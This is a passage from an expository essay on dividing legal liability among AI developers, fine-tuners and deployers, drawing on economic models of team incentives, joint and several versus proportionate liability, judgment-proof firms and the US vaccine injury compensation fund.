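Replacing strict liability on one firm with an equal split among three more than doubles harm if the firms' safety work is perfectly substitutable, because the one liable firm could have done all of it. The change does not affect harm if the firms' work is independent. It may cut harm by two thirds if safety depends on the least careful firm, because a firm that bears all the liability gains nothing from its own care when its partners take none.

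Splitting liability into equal thirds works less well when the firms' safety efforts are milder complements. If harm falls by 60 times the sixth root of the product of the three firms' spending, equal thirds reduces harm to $700m at best. When safety depends on the weakest link, making each firm liable for the whole harm can sustain too much spending, up to $225m per firm, which is more than twice the efficient level.

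### Firms that act in turn

AI firms usually choose their safety work in turn, starting with the developer. If each firm can see what the earlier ones spent, this order solves the weakest-link problem. When three firms split liability equally, the developer knows that its partners will match whatever it spends, up to $100m, so all three spend $100m.

When the firms' safety work is perfectly substitutable, moving first lets the developer avoid doing any. Under equal thirds, the deployer, which moves last, will add whatever brings total spending up to $33m, so each dollar the developer spends just saves the deployer a dollar. The developer and the fine-tuner therefore spend nothing, and the deployer pays for all the safety work despite having the least influence over the model. Harm is still $700m.

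A better rule for dividing the bill can fix this. *Efficiency in sequential partnerships* (Strausz, 1999) studies partners who work one after another and learn something about what earlier partners did, but cannot prove it in court. It shows that the proceeds can be shared so that everyone works efficiently and the shares add up to exactly what the team produced. A court needs to see only the final result, because later partners adjust their work to what they observe, and so their knowledge affects that result. The rule does not need unlimited penalties, and it withstands renegotiation, sabotage and some noise.

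How far Strausz's result applies to AI firms depends a lot on how well each firm can judge the work done before its own. A hospital can run its own tests on a clinical assistant, but it can't easily find out how the developer chose the training data or which failures the developer decided to ignore. The result is therefore more promising for a fine-tuner and a hospital that work closely together than for a developer with thousands of customers.

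### A safety floor for the last firm

A developer has even more reason to leave safety work to its customers if the law requires them to finish it. This is the main finding of Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's model, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The model covers minimum safety standards, or floors, and includes no accidents, victims or damages. In it, firms invest in safety because customers pay more for a safer product.

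The model has two players, a developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's AI model and sells the product. First, a regulator announces a minimum safety level for either firm or both. The developer then chooses how much performance and safety to build in. The specialist can add to both but cannot reduce either, so the model leaves out fine-tuning that undoes earlier safety work. Finally, the firms divide the revenue in fixed proportions. If either firm refuses to take part, both earn nothing.

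In the main worked example, revenue equals the product's performance plus its safety, and each firm receives half. Raising safety costs a firm the square of the increase. Without regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25, where a slight further increase would cost it as much as its half of the added revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason, so the final product's safety is 0.5.

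Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The rule makes the product less safe, because the developer can now spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist to supply the whole 0.4. The developer's revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises. The specialist's profit from safety falls from 0.1875 to 0.04, which is still better than quitting.

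In this case, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect. A floor above 0.5 makes the product safer, but the developer still contributes nothing until the floor reaches about 0.75, the point at which the specialist would quit without help.

Without the floor, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does. With it, the specialist must make up whatever the developer leaves out, so the specialist's work becomes a substitute for the developer's. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever costs are quadratic and both firms would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. A floor on the developer alone does not backfire. In simulations of almost 50,000 cases, the problem still appeared when the firms negotiated their revenue shares, under all three methods of bargaining.

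Suitable floors on both firms can make both better off. In the worked case, the best combination requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1. Final safety doubles, and each firm's profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms do not reach these levels on their own because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half the revenue, which is the team problem. They could promise each other to do more, but the developer knows that the specialist would gain by breaking its promise once the developer had invested.

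In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer writes that the model does not show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes, so applying it to liability takes some care. The closest parallel in liability law is probably a negligence rule that applies only to the specialist. If the specialist reliably meets the court's standard, the developer can cut its own work and leave the specialist to catch up. Sharing the cost of harm between the two would weaken the developer's incentive to do this, because the developer would pay for part of the harm caused by the drop from 0.5 to 0.4. Some incentive would remain, because the developer would still pay none of the specialist's extra safety costs.

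### Competing firms and negotiated fees

In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a weak minimum safety standard for downstream firms has no effect. One developer sells access to several competing firms, and only those firms bear the cost of accidents. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, and the firms do further safety training before competing for customers.

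The developer's training data add to the firm's own, but count for less because they are less relevant to the firm's product. Each additional example prevents less harm than the one before, so every firm aims for a certain total. Suppose a firm's target is 10,000 examples. If the developer's data are worth 4,000 of the firm's own examples, the firm collects 6,000 more, and if the developer does nothing, the firm collects all 10,000. A legal minimum of 9,000 makes no difference because it is below the target, so the developer cannot use it to shift work onto the firm.

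Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to their model's quadratic costs and its lack of competition and fee bargaining. The returns to safety seem to matter most. In the worked case where the floor backfires, customers pay the same amount for each further unit of safety, and the specialist's first improvement costs little whatever level of safety the developer reached. The specialist therefore adds a fixed amount of safety instead of aiming for a particular total. Diminishing returns seem more realistic for everyday errors such as bad advice, so weak floors may be less dangerous for these errors than the backfiring result suggests.

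The developer may still do too little, because it pays the full cost of its safety training but receives only part of the value through fees. Suppose it receives half the value through a flat subscription, and the usefulness of its data is proportional to the square root of their quantity. As long as the downstream firms still add their own data, the developer collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. It invests even less if it charges per use.

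The downstream firms would gain as a group by paying the developer to do more safety work, but each negotiates its fee separately. This often wastes money without reducing safety. For example, ten hospitals might each pay for training that the developer could have done once.

Competition, however, pushes the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. For example, if five firms sell products halfway along Tsoy's scale of similarity and accidents are inversely proportional to safety data, each firm aims for about 1.5 times as much data as would maximise the industry's profits. That may not be too much for society, because those profits do not count any harm to users that the firms do not pay for.

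An extension in Tsoy's appendix comes closer than the other AI models to the question of collective liability. It makes the developer liable for accidents along with the downstream firms. If the law only divides the existing accident costs between them, neither safety investment nor anyone's profit changes, because the developer raises its fee to cover what it expects to pay.

Splitting liability sharply cut each firm's care in the three-firm example, but it does not reduce safety in the extension because each contract there sets both the fee and the downstream firm's safety work. The two sides therefore act like the cooperating firms under equal thirds. If the contract fixed only the fee, the downstream firm would choose its safety work afterwards and consider only its own share of the accident costs, so splitting liability would reduce safety.

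Adding liability for the developer, on top of what the downstream firms already pay, makes each accident more expensive, which raises investment in safety. But it also makes the business less profitable, so firms use the model less and have less reason to improve it. Safety rises if training can prevent most of the new costs, but may fall if most of them are unavoidable.

### When the user can't see how good the tool is

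De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, assume that an AI firm and its customer cannot write such a contract, because the customer cannot see how much the firm invested in accuracy. The customer is an expert, such as a doctor, who must choose between a safe option and a risky one, such as surgery. The expert can buy an AI tool that recommends one of them. The recommendation is right unless the tool hallucinates, in which case it is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the answer, which exposes some hallucinations.

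If only the expert is liable, the expert checks exactly as much as is worthwhile, but the AI firm invests nothing in accuracy because it pays no damages and cannot charge more for an improvement that customers can't see. If only the AI firm is liable, it invests in accuracy, though less than would be best for society, and the expert usually checks too little. An expert who fears that a bad outcome will hurt their reputation may also check too often or avoid a useful tool altogether.

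In De Chiara and colleagues' numerical example, the risky option is worth 4 to the expert, but there is a 30% chance that it is unsafe, in which case it causes harm of 20 and a reputational loss of 4 for the expert. Checking costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. Making the expert liable produces more total value if the existing technology is reliable between about 14% and 65% of the time. Above that range, making the AI firm liable is better, because improving the tool is worth more than having the expert check it.

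They discuss shared liability only briefly. As the expert's share rises, the expert's decisions improve but the AI firm invests less. By their numbers, though, an expert who bears half the damages never checks, however unreliable the tool is. The expert starts checking only at a share of about 57% when the tool is 50% reliable, and about 74% when it is 80% reliable. An equal split is therefore worse than making the AI firm pay all the damages, because the expert checks in neither case and the split gives the AI firm only half the reason to improve its tool.

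An unequal split can work slightly better than making the expert pay all the damages. At 50% reliability, an expert who bears 60% of the damages still checks, and the AI firm has some reason to improve accuracy. The gain is small because checking and accuracy are substitutes. An AI firm that expects its customers to catch most hallucinations saves little by preventing them, so better checking can lead to a worse tool.

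The trade-off disappears if customers can see how accurate the tool is. The AI firm can then charge for improvements, and making the expert liable leads both the firm and the expert to act efficiently. Reliable independent testing could therefore do much of what shared liability is meant to do, at least for failures that a test can detect.

AI firms can also take on liability voluntarily. De Chiara and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims over material its AI software generates. They suggest that such a promise can reassure customers that the firm will invest in preventing these claims, because it would have to pay for them.

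### Failures that spread down the chain

Sometimes it is clear where a failure began. If a developer's model goes offline, the fine-tuner's product stops working, and so does the hospital's service. Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman (2024) study such chains under strict liability in *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment*. Each firm spends money to make its own failure less likely, without seeing what the others spend. If one firm fails, every firm after it in the chain fails too.

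Safety spending by earlier firms makes safety spending by later firms more worthwhile, so later firms invest more when earlier firms become more reliable. For example, a hospital gains little from a backup system for its own computers if the developer's service is often down. Unlike in the weakest-link example, there is only one stable outcome for any given division of losses, because the first firm's best choice does not depend on anyone else's, the second firm's depends only on the first's, and so on down the chain.

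The obvious rule is to make the first firm to fail pay for everything, but that is usually inefficient. Suppose the developer's failure costs the fine-tuner $1m, the hospital $1m and the hospital's patients $10m. Suppose also that with efficient spending, the fine-tuner and the hospital would each have had a 10% chance of failing even if everyone before them had succeeded. Some of the $12m would then probably have happened anyway. The developer's failure added only $10m to the expected loss:

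$1m + 0.9 × $1m + 0.9 × 0.9 × $10m = $10m

If the developer pays $10m, it has the right incentive. In the version Gudmundsson and colleagues prefer, the fine-tuner and the hospital pay $1m each. These payments do not make either firm less careful, because its own safety spending does not affect whether the developer fails or how much the firm then pays.

The payments add up to the loss, and every firm still takes efficient care. This is possible because the rule depends on which firm failed first, which Holmström assumed nobody knew. The rule also requires someone to know each firm's potential losses and how much its spending reduces its chance of failure.

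If the first firm to fail must pay for the whole loss, firms spend too much on safety, and the waste has no upper limit. In an extreme case, almost the entire loss falls at the end of a long chain, and each firm spends nearly as much as that loss to avoid being the one that fails, so ten firms could together spend almost $10m to prevent a loss of $1m.

This approach works better for outages than for bad advice. Monitoring software can usually show which service stopped first. But when a clinical assistant recommends the wrong dose, there may be no first failure, because each firm's lapse existed before the patient arrived.

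Companies in other industries already share such losses. Gudmundsson and colleagues mention that Sanyo and Lenovo split the cost of a 2007 laptop battery recall, even though the fault lay in Sanyo's design. They also mention Takata, which filed for bankruptcy after its defective airbags led to one of the largest recalls in the car industry, leaving carmakers to cover part of the cost.

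## Joint and several liability and firms that cannot pay

Joint and several liability makes solvent firms cover the shares of those that cannot pay, much as carmakers did when Takata went bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, victims bear that loss. The choice between the two rules also affects safety, especially when one firm is *judgment-proof*, meaning too poor to pay the damages it owes. AI supply chains may contain many such firms, since a small company with little money can adapt a large model for hospitals.

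### How a victim collects

Suppose the patient who lost $900,000 sues all three firms, wins against the fine-tuner and the hospital, and loses against the developer. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $900,000 from the hospital. If the law gives the hospital a right of contribution, it can claim the fine-tuner's share from the fine-tuner. As Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) explain in *Joint Tortfeasors*, a survey of the economics, courts usually set these shares equally or by degree of fault. With equal shares, the fine-tuner owes the hospital $450,000. If the fine-tuner has only $90,000, the hospital bears the other $810,000.

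Under proportionate liability, with the harm divided into thirds, the patient collects $300,000 from the hospital, $90,000 from the fine-tuner and nothing from the developer. The patient is left $510,000 short because the developer won its case and the fine-tuner ran out of money.

Courts differ on how much a settlement reduces what the other firms owe. If the fine-tuner settles early for $50,000 and the other two firms lose at trial, some courts subtract only the $50,000, so the developer and the hospital owe $850,000. Others subtract the fine-tuner's full $300,000 share, so the two firms owe $600,000 and the patient loses the $250,000 difference. Under the first method, a low settlement increases what the other firms owe, so judges sometimes hold a hearing on whether the amount was adequate.

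Few US states now apply pure joint and several liability or pure proportionate liability. *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability* (2015) lists eight states for each. Some mixed systems divide a defendant's uncollectable share between the remaining defendants and the victim, according to how responsible each was for the injury.

### When victims may fail to prove their case

Joint and several liability can increase what firms expect to pay even if they can all pay in full. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a $100 claim against two equally responsible firms, with a 50% chance of success against each. Under proportionate liability, the victim expects to collect $50. Under joint and several liability, the victim collects the full $100 by winning against either firm. If the two outcomes are independent, the victim has a 75% chance of doing so and expects to collect $75. If the victim always wins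 or loses against both firms together, the expected amount is $50 under either rule.

The same difference affects safety effort. Suppose the developer, fine-tuner and deployer in the three-firm example are strictly liable, but for each firm, victims have an independent 50% chance of proving that its product contributed to the harm. Under proportionate liability, each firm's stake is about 17% and annual harm is $800m. Under joint and several liability, each firm's stake is about 29% and annual harm is $725m.

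How much this matters for AI depends on what the patient finds hard to prove. If the hard part is showing that the wrong dose caused the bleeding, the patient will probably either win against all three firms or lose against all three. If the patient must show separately what the developer did in training and what the hospital did in monitoring, the outcomes against each firm are closer to independent, and joint and several liability adds more.

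Joint and several liability also makes claims harder to settle when their outcomes are independent. In the $100 example, a victim who expects $75 from a trial would want $37.50 from each firm. But if one firm pays that, the other faces only a 50% chance of owing the remaining $62.50, or $31.25 on average, so it prefers a trial. When the victim would either win against both firms or lose to both, joint and several liability encourages settlement if litigation is cheap, but may discourage it if litigation is expensive.

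### Why a negligence standard can work

In the three-firm example, strict liability split equally leads each firm to spend $11.1m on safety when $100m would be efficient. If a court can see what each firm spent, it can correct this by excusing any firm that spent at least $100m and charging careless firms, jointly and severally, for the extra harm their carelessness caused.

If the developer alone cuts its spending from $100m to $11.1m, it saves $88.9m but harm rises by $133m. Its partners met the standard, so the developer owes the entire $133m and is better off spending the $100m. If all three firms cut back together, they save $267m and owe $400m. However the court divides the $400m, at least one firm pays more than it saved and would do better to meet the standard. The only stable outcome is for all three to take efficient care.

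Kornhauser and Revesz make this argument for two firms that dump waste in the same landfill. They add that the result is essentially the same if a careless firm owes the whole loss, including harm that proper care would not have prevented. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, had already argued that efficient care under negligence does not require a right of contribution, because there are no damages to share if every firm meets the standard.

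Holmström's theorem does not apply here because the court observes care, so a firm's payment can depend on it. The payments also no longer add up to the harm, because when all three firms are careful, they pay nothing and the victims bear the remaining $300m.

Proportionate liability can spoil this result even when every firm is solvent. If only the developer is careless, it owes a third of the extra $133m of harm, or $44m, which is half what it saved by cutting back. Nobody pays the other two thirds because the firms responsible for those shares were careful. In this example, the court could make the developer comply by charging it a third of all the harm, or $144m, instead of a third of the extra harm.

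However, the court must compare each of the three firms' actual care with the efficient level and estimate how much harm any difference caused. The efficient level for one firm also depends on what the others can do. If the fine-tuner can cheaply add a program that catches most wrong doses, the court should expect the developer to do less training on dosing.

If the court can see only part of the developer's safety work and sets its standard too low, at $25m, the developer will spend $25m. It saves $75m, but harm rises by $100m. Joint and several liability does not help, because no firm has broken the standard.

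### Sharing by care without finding fault

Friedman (2018), in *Reforming Torts and Reducing Accidents*, describes a "liability-sharing rule" in which each party's share of the loss depends on how much care the parties took. A court that can observe their care can apply this rule without finding that anyone was careless.

For example, suppose each of the three firms spends $100m and pays a third of the remaining $300m in harm. If the developer spends $1m less, harm rises by about $1m. With a fixed one-third share, the developer would pay only $333,000 of that increase. If the court also raises the developer's share by 0.22 percentage points, the developer pays another $667,000, so its extra payments cancel out the $1m it saved. The other two firms' shares fall by a combined 0.22 percentage points, so total payments still equal the harm.

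This adjustment gives all three firms efficient incentives without relying on a careless firm, a refund or an outsider who keeps a surplus. It therefore suits no-fault collective liability better than the negligence standard does. But it requires a reliable measure of each firm's care, and the right adjustment depends on how much harm would remain if every firm took efficient care. Each firm would also have a reason to spend on the safety work that the court could measure most easily.

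### Strict liability when every firm can pay

Joint and several liability does not solve the team problem without a way to measure each firm's care. Kornhauser and Revesz show that under strict liability, firms take the same care under joint and several liability as under proportionate liability if every firm is solvent and victims can prove their claims. Under both rules, the firms together pay the full loss, and each still passes part of the cost of its own carelessness to the others.

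In their landfill model, this can happen even when shares depend on what each firm did. Suppose two firms each dump ten barrels, and the damage in thousands of dollars is the square of the total number of barrels. The twenty barrels cause $400,000 of damage, and each firm pays half. If one firm dumps an eleventh barrel, damage rises by $41,000 to $441,000. That firm's share rises to 11/21, so its bill increases by $31,000. The other firm pays the remaining $10,000 of the increase, even though it dumped nothing more.

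The first firm has a stake of about 76%, compared with 50% under equal shares, but it still dumps too much. Kornhauser and Revesz cite a solution by Miceli and Segerson (1991), which charges each firm for the damage its own waste added. With ten barrels each, either firm's waste raises damage from $100,000 to $400,000, so each pays $300,000. Together they pay $600,000 for $400,000 of damage. As with whole-harm liability, efficient care requires the firms to pay more than the victims lost.

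### A fine-tuner with $30m

If one firm is judgment-proof, the two rules lead to different levels of care. Suppose the fine-tuner in the three-firm example can pay only $30m per accident, although its one-third share is $100m. Its stake falls to 0.1, so it spends $1m on safety. Under proportionate liability, the other firms each still owe $100m and spend $11.1m. Harm rises from $700m to about $747m, and victims go without about $174m a year of the compensation they are owed.

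Under joint and several liability, the solvent firms must cover the missing $70m per accident. If the whole shortfall falls on the developer, its stake rises to 0.57 and its spending to about $32m. The fine-tuner does not change its behaviour, because it loses its last $30m either way.

| Rule | Fine-tuner's spending | Developer's spending | Deployer's spending | Harm | Harm plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
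| Equal thirds, all solvent | $11.1m | $11.1m | $11.1m | $700m | $733m |
| Proportionate liability | $1m | $11.1m | $11.1m | $747m | $770m |
| Joint and several; developer covers the shortfall | $1m | $32.1m | $11.1m | $700m | $744m |
| Joint and several; developer and deployer split the shortfall | $1m | $20.3m | $20.3m | $700m | $742m |

Joint and several liability brings harm back to $700m because the three stakes again add up to one, and harm depends only on their sum under the square-root formula. But the safety work costs more than it did when every firm was solvent, because the developer must take expensive precautions while the fine-tuner leaves cheap ones undone. Splitting the shortfall reduces this waste slightly.

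Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, gives insurance as the first of three reasons for joint liability, meaning that one wrongdoer pays the damages another cannot. In this example, the insurance protects victims and makes the developer more careful. It does not make the fine-tuner more careful unless the developer can influence the fine-tuner's work.

### How one insolvent firm can create another

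A larger liability bill can also make a solvent firm less careful. Suppose a developer has $110m in assets and works with a fine-tuner that has none. Their product is certain to fail, and the failure will cause $80m of harm if the developer releases it gradually. A rapid release earns the developer another $50m but raises the harm to $200m. A gradual release is better for society because it gives up $50m to prevent $120m of harm.

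| Rule | Developer's net cost, gradual release | Developer's net cost, rapid release |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $80m | $110m in damages − $50m gained = $60m |
| Proportionate liability, equal halves | $40m | $100m in damages − $50m gained = $50m |

Under joint and several liability, the developer prefers the rapid release because bankruptcy would spare it from paying $90m of the damages. Under proportionate liability, it can afford its share of either failure, so it chooses the gradual release. It would release gradually under both rules if it had more than $130m in assets, and rapidly under both if it had less than $90m.

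Kornhauser and Revesz call this the "domino" effect. They first analysed it in 1990 and found that, under both strict liability and negligence, neither rule is always better when firms have limited assets. A firm with ample assets takes better care under joint and several liability because it bears the full cost of its own decisions, but a firm with moderate assets may act as if it had none. They note that the effect disappears in a model by Watts, where one firm's chance of insolvency does not depend on the other's.

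The three-firm example has no domino effect because safety spending in it changes how often accidents happen, not how large they are. A firm that loses $110m in each accident always gains from having fewer. The effect appears when safety spending limits the size of a disaster whose damages could exceed the firm's assets. Joint and several liability is therefore better suited to frequent dosing errors than to a rare failure that hits thousands of hospitals at once, unless the developer can pay for such a failure too.

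### Hiring a firm that cannot pay

Firms' choice of partners and the contracts they write with them may strengthen or defeat a liability rule. According to *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, economists generally favour joint and several liability where one party is better placed to monitor and control the others, such as a main building contractor with its subcontractors, but may prefer proportionate liability where the parties act independently. A hospital that commissions a custom product from one fine-tuner resembles the main contractor, whereas a developer selling access to thousands of customers does not.

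If a company can tie its manager's pay to care, fining either of them has the same effect, as Segerson and Tietenberg showed. Pommey (2020), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, finds that this equivalence fails when the person or firm doing the safety work may be unable to pay. In the model, a client hires a contractor to prevent accidents but cannot observe the contractor's effort. If the total penalty is *F*, the contractor's share is *α* and the contractor's assets are *l*, the pair together expects to pay

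*(1 − α)F + E[*min*(l, αF)]*

after an accident. The second term is the average amount the authorities can collect from the contractor. Increasing the contractor's share lowers the total whenever the contractor might not be able to pay it.

Suppose a hospital hires a fine-tuner that has only $30m, and an accident carries a $300m penalty. If the law charges only the fine-tuner, the two firms together lose $30m. If it charges each of them half, they lose $180m ($150m from the hospital and $30m from the fine-tuner). If it charges only the hospital, they lose the full $300m. Charging only the hospital therefore gives it the strongest reason to reward the fine-tuner for avoiding accidents, even though the fine-tuner does the safety work.

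Charging the client in full therefore produces the most care, provided the client has most of the bargaining power. The level of care is still below the efficient level, because motivating a contractor with few assets is expensive. If the contractor has most of the bargaining power, this rule can produce too much care. It can also drive the client out of business, or fail because the client is insolvent too.

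Pommey also considers a rule that lets the authorities try to collect the contractor's unpaid share from the client. The more likely they are to succeed, the more care the contractor takes. If success is certain, the original division of the penalty no longer matters. Joint and several liability has the same effect when the client is solvent and the victim can easily collect from it.

When two partners both do safety work and either might be insolvent, the best division of penalties is close to equal, with more falling on the partner that tends to be richer. If the division is lopsided, the partners can avoid paying penalties by agreeing that the one facing the smaller penalty will keep the profits if an accident happens. The other then has little for the authorities to collect. A developer and a fine-tuner that share revenue could write such a contract, though courts can sometimes recover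 money that a firm moved to avoid its debts.

Large companies sometimes use poorer firms to shield themselves from liability. Pommey cites a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins, which found that when an input is risky to make, large firms prefer to buy it from small firms with few assets. But this strategy can backfire if the client is liable for the poorer firm's carelessness. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) applies this idea to the oil industry, which contracted out less after the *Exxon Valdez* spill increased its exposure to liability. An AI developer might similarly bring risky work in-house if it had to pay for its contractors' failures.

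### Choosing safer suppliers

Customers can also encourage safety by avoiding suppliers whose accidents they might have to pay for. *The "Polluter Pays Principle"* (Boyd and Ingberman, 1996) models a supplier whose work creates a risk and the customers who buy from it. If the supplier cannot pay for an accident, the law may extend liability to its customers, either in proportion to their purchases or jointly and severally.

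Customers can see how much capital a supplier has but not how much it spends on safety. A supplier with more capital has more to lose, so it takes more care. Once customers are liable for the supplier's unpaid damages, they will pay more to buy from a well-capitalised supplier, which gives suppliers a reason to invest in both capital and safety. If all customers are equally wealthy, making them liable too is always better than holding only the supplier liable, unless the supplier would already have enough capital to pay for any accident.

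Differences in wealth create a problem for joint and several liability. Suppose a fine-tuner serves one large hospital group and nine small clinics, then goes bankrupt after an accident and leaves $300m unpaid, or $30m per customer. Each clinic can pay only $5m. Under proportionate liability, the hospital group pays its $30m. Under joint and several liability, it pays $255m because it also covers what the clinics cannot pay. The group would probably prefer a supplier that does not serve small clinics.

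If the hospital group leaves, the market may lose economies of scale. Boyd and Ingberman find that proportionate liability still improves on holding only the supplier liable, as long as the supplier can charge rich and poor customers different prices. Joint and several liability is better still if economies of scale are large enough to keep all customers together. If they are too small to do so under either rule, the two rules have the same effect. If they fall in between, joint and several liability can drive rich customers away and leave society worse off than if only the supplier were liable.

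Training a general AI model is expensive and serving another customer is cheap, which suggests that rich and poor customers would stay with the same developer. Fine-tuners probably have smaller economies of scale, so rich and poor hospitals may be more likely to use different fine-tuners. The comparison with developers is uncertain because Boyd and Ingberman assume competitive markets and warn that this assumption may fail when economies of scale are large. They also assume that customers know one another's finances, but a hospital buying clinical software usually doesn't know the finances of the other buyers.

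### Accidental deaths after reform

Most US states have weakened joint and several liability. In *Accidental death and the rule of joint and several liability*, Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012) found that these reforms reduced death rates for many types of accident. They argue that judgment-proof parties became more careful because they were more likely to end up in court.

When a victim can collect everything from a rich defendant, also suing a judgment-proof firm adds legal costs but recovers little extra money. The rich defendant also has little reason to bring that firm in, because a claim for contribution would recover little. The judgment-proof firm may therefore stay out of the lawsuit. After reform, the rich defendant pays less if it can show that another party caused part of the harm, so it brings the judgment-proof firm into court. That firm then risks losing whatever assets it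 has, which gives it a reason to take more care.

This reverses the usual prediction because earlier models generally assumed that all the firms would be in court. In Kornhauser and Revesz's analysis, for example, the victim sues both polluters together. The mechanism is plausible, but more care by the poorer firm does not guarantee less harm. Suppose that, under joint and several liability, nobody sues the fine-tuner in the three-firm example. The fine-tuner spends nothing on safety, while the developer covers two thirds of the harm and spends $44m on safety. After a switch to proportionate liability, the fine-tuner spends $1m, but the developer cuts its spending to $11.1m and harm rises from $700m to $747m.

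Harm would fall only if each dollar the fine-tuner spent prevented at least 1.8 times as much harm as a dollar spent by another firm. Reform works better if safety depends on the weakest link. In the earlier weakest-link example, raising the fine-tuner's stake from zero to 0.1 would allow harm to fall from $900m to $720m. Deaths could therefore have fallen in Carvell and colleagues' study because judgment-proof parties controlled precautions that nobody else could replace.

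But a fall in deaths does not prove that these parties took more care. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2007) suggest that deaths may fall because lower liability costs reduce the prices of medicines, safety equipment and medical services, so people buy more of them. People may also take more precautions themselves if they expect less compensation. Rubin and Shepherd link accidental death rates to several other legal reforms, including caps on damages for pain and suffering, so a study of joint and several liability has to separate its effect from the effects of those reforms.

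Evidence from hospitals is consistent with Carvell and colleagues' results. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of research on malpractice law, describes Iizuka's study of US hospital discharges from 1994 to 2007. The study found that joint and several liability reform reduced preventable medical complications, while caps on punitive damages increased them. Because the two reforms had opposite effects, it is less likely that any cut in liability would have reduced harm, but the study does not show whether the improvement came from judgment-proof defendants. Many doctors and hospitals carry insurance, so the explanation could be different in medicine.

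Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, criticised a different study of tort reform and accidental deaths for relying heavily on changes in the first year after a new law. The group thought such a quick effect implausible because tort trials typically take about two years from filing to a final verdict or judgment. Firms and insurers can respond before the first verdict, but judgment-proof parties with no insurer or legal department seem the least likely to do so.

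Carvell and colleagues' finding is the strongest evidence here that making richer firms pay for poorer ones can reduce safety. But the study compared two ways of dividing liability in court and did not test a no-fault fund. A judgment-proof fine-tuner would also escape scrutiny under a fund that paid out without investigating who contributed to an accident, unless the fund had charged it a risk-rated levy beforehand.

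## The vaccine injury fund and New Zealand's accident scheme

In the United States, a fund has paid for vaccine injuries since 1988, and New Zealand has paid for almost all accidental injuries through a public scheme since 1974. Both restrict lawsuits, and neither charges a maker more when its product injures more people. Before these schemes, people could sue American vaccine makers under state law, sometimes without having to prove carelessness. In New Zealand, insurers paid most claims against drivers and employers, who therefore had less of their own money at risk.

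### A vaccine with one maker left

The American scheme grew out of a vaccine shortage, whose history the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). In the 1970s and 1980s, many parents blamed their children's disabilities on DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Families filed nine product-liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, and by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three domestic makers left the market, and the third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

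If Lederle's estimate was right, no amount of care would have made the business worth keeping. Losing a vaccine also harms people who never bought it, because vaccination slows the spread of disease. Justice Breyer, who sided with the majority in *Bruesewitz*, noted that routine vaccination had cut whooping cough in the United States from more than 200,000 cases a year to about 2,300, and deaths from about 4,000 to about 12. A maker cannot charge these people for that protection. If it must also pay for every side effect, it may leave the market even though society badly needs the vaccine.

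Congress responded in 1986 with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, now part of the *Public Health Service Act*. The 1986 law made it easier for victims to get compensation and protected vaccine makers from most lawsuits.

### From a flu shot to a payment

Suppose a nurse injects a flu vaccine too high in a patient's arm, and seven months later the patient still cannot lift that arm. To qualify, an injury must last more than six months, cause death, or lead to both a hospital stay and surgery. The patient has three years from the first symptom to file a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims. The petition names the health secretary as the defendant, so neither the vaccine's maker nor the nurse has to answer it.

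The patient may not have to prove what caused the injury. The government's Vaccine Injury Table lists the injuries it accepts for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination each must appear. Shoulder injuries have been on the table since 2017 and must begin within 48 hours. If the patient's injury began in that time, the law presumes that the vaccination caused it, and the fund pays unless the evidence points to another cause. For an injury not on the table, the patient must supply a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a plausible interval between vaccination and injury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

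One of up to eight special masters, who work much like judges, decides the petition. The statute gives them 240 days, not counting suspensions, but the process takes two to three years on average, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the programme. Among petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 that ended in compensation, settlements accounted for 59%, government concessions for 36% and contested rulings for 5%.

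The award covers lost earnings, medical costs that no insurer pays, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. For a death, the fund pays a fixed $250,000. It also pays the patient's lawyer, often even when the claim fails. The patient has 90 days to accept the result or reject it and sue. In *Bruesewitz*, the government told the Supreme Court that 99.8% of successful claimants had accepted their awards.

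By 1 August 2026, claimants had filed 30,096 petitions. The programme had found 13,310 compensable, dismissed 13,360 and paid out about $5.6bn. A typical claimant's chances are better today than this even split suggests, since 80% of petitions decided in fiscal 2025 succeeded. More than 4,300 of the dismissals came in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, and most of those were probably claims that vaccines cause autism, which special masters had rejected in test cases.

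HRSA summarizes the rate as about one compensated person per million doses, but its own figures work out to nearly two. From 2006 to 2024, 11,050 people received compensation and 5.65 billion doses were distributed. Compensation is still rare, but the rate is a poor estimate of how often vaccines cause injury because it counts only people who claimed and won, including those who settled without any finding that a vaccine hurt them.

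### Who decides what counts

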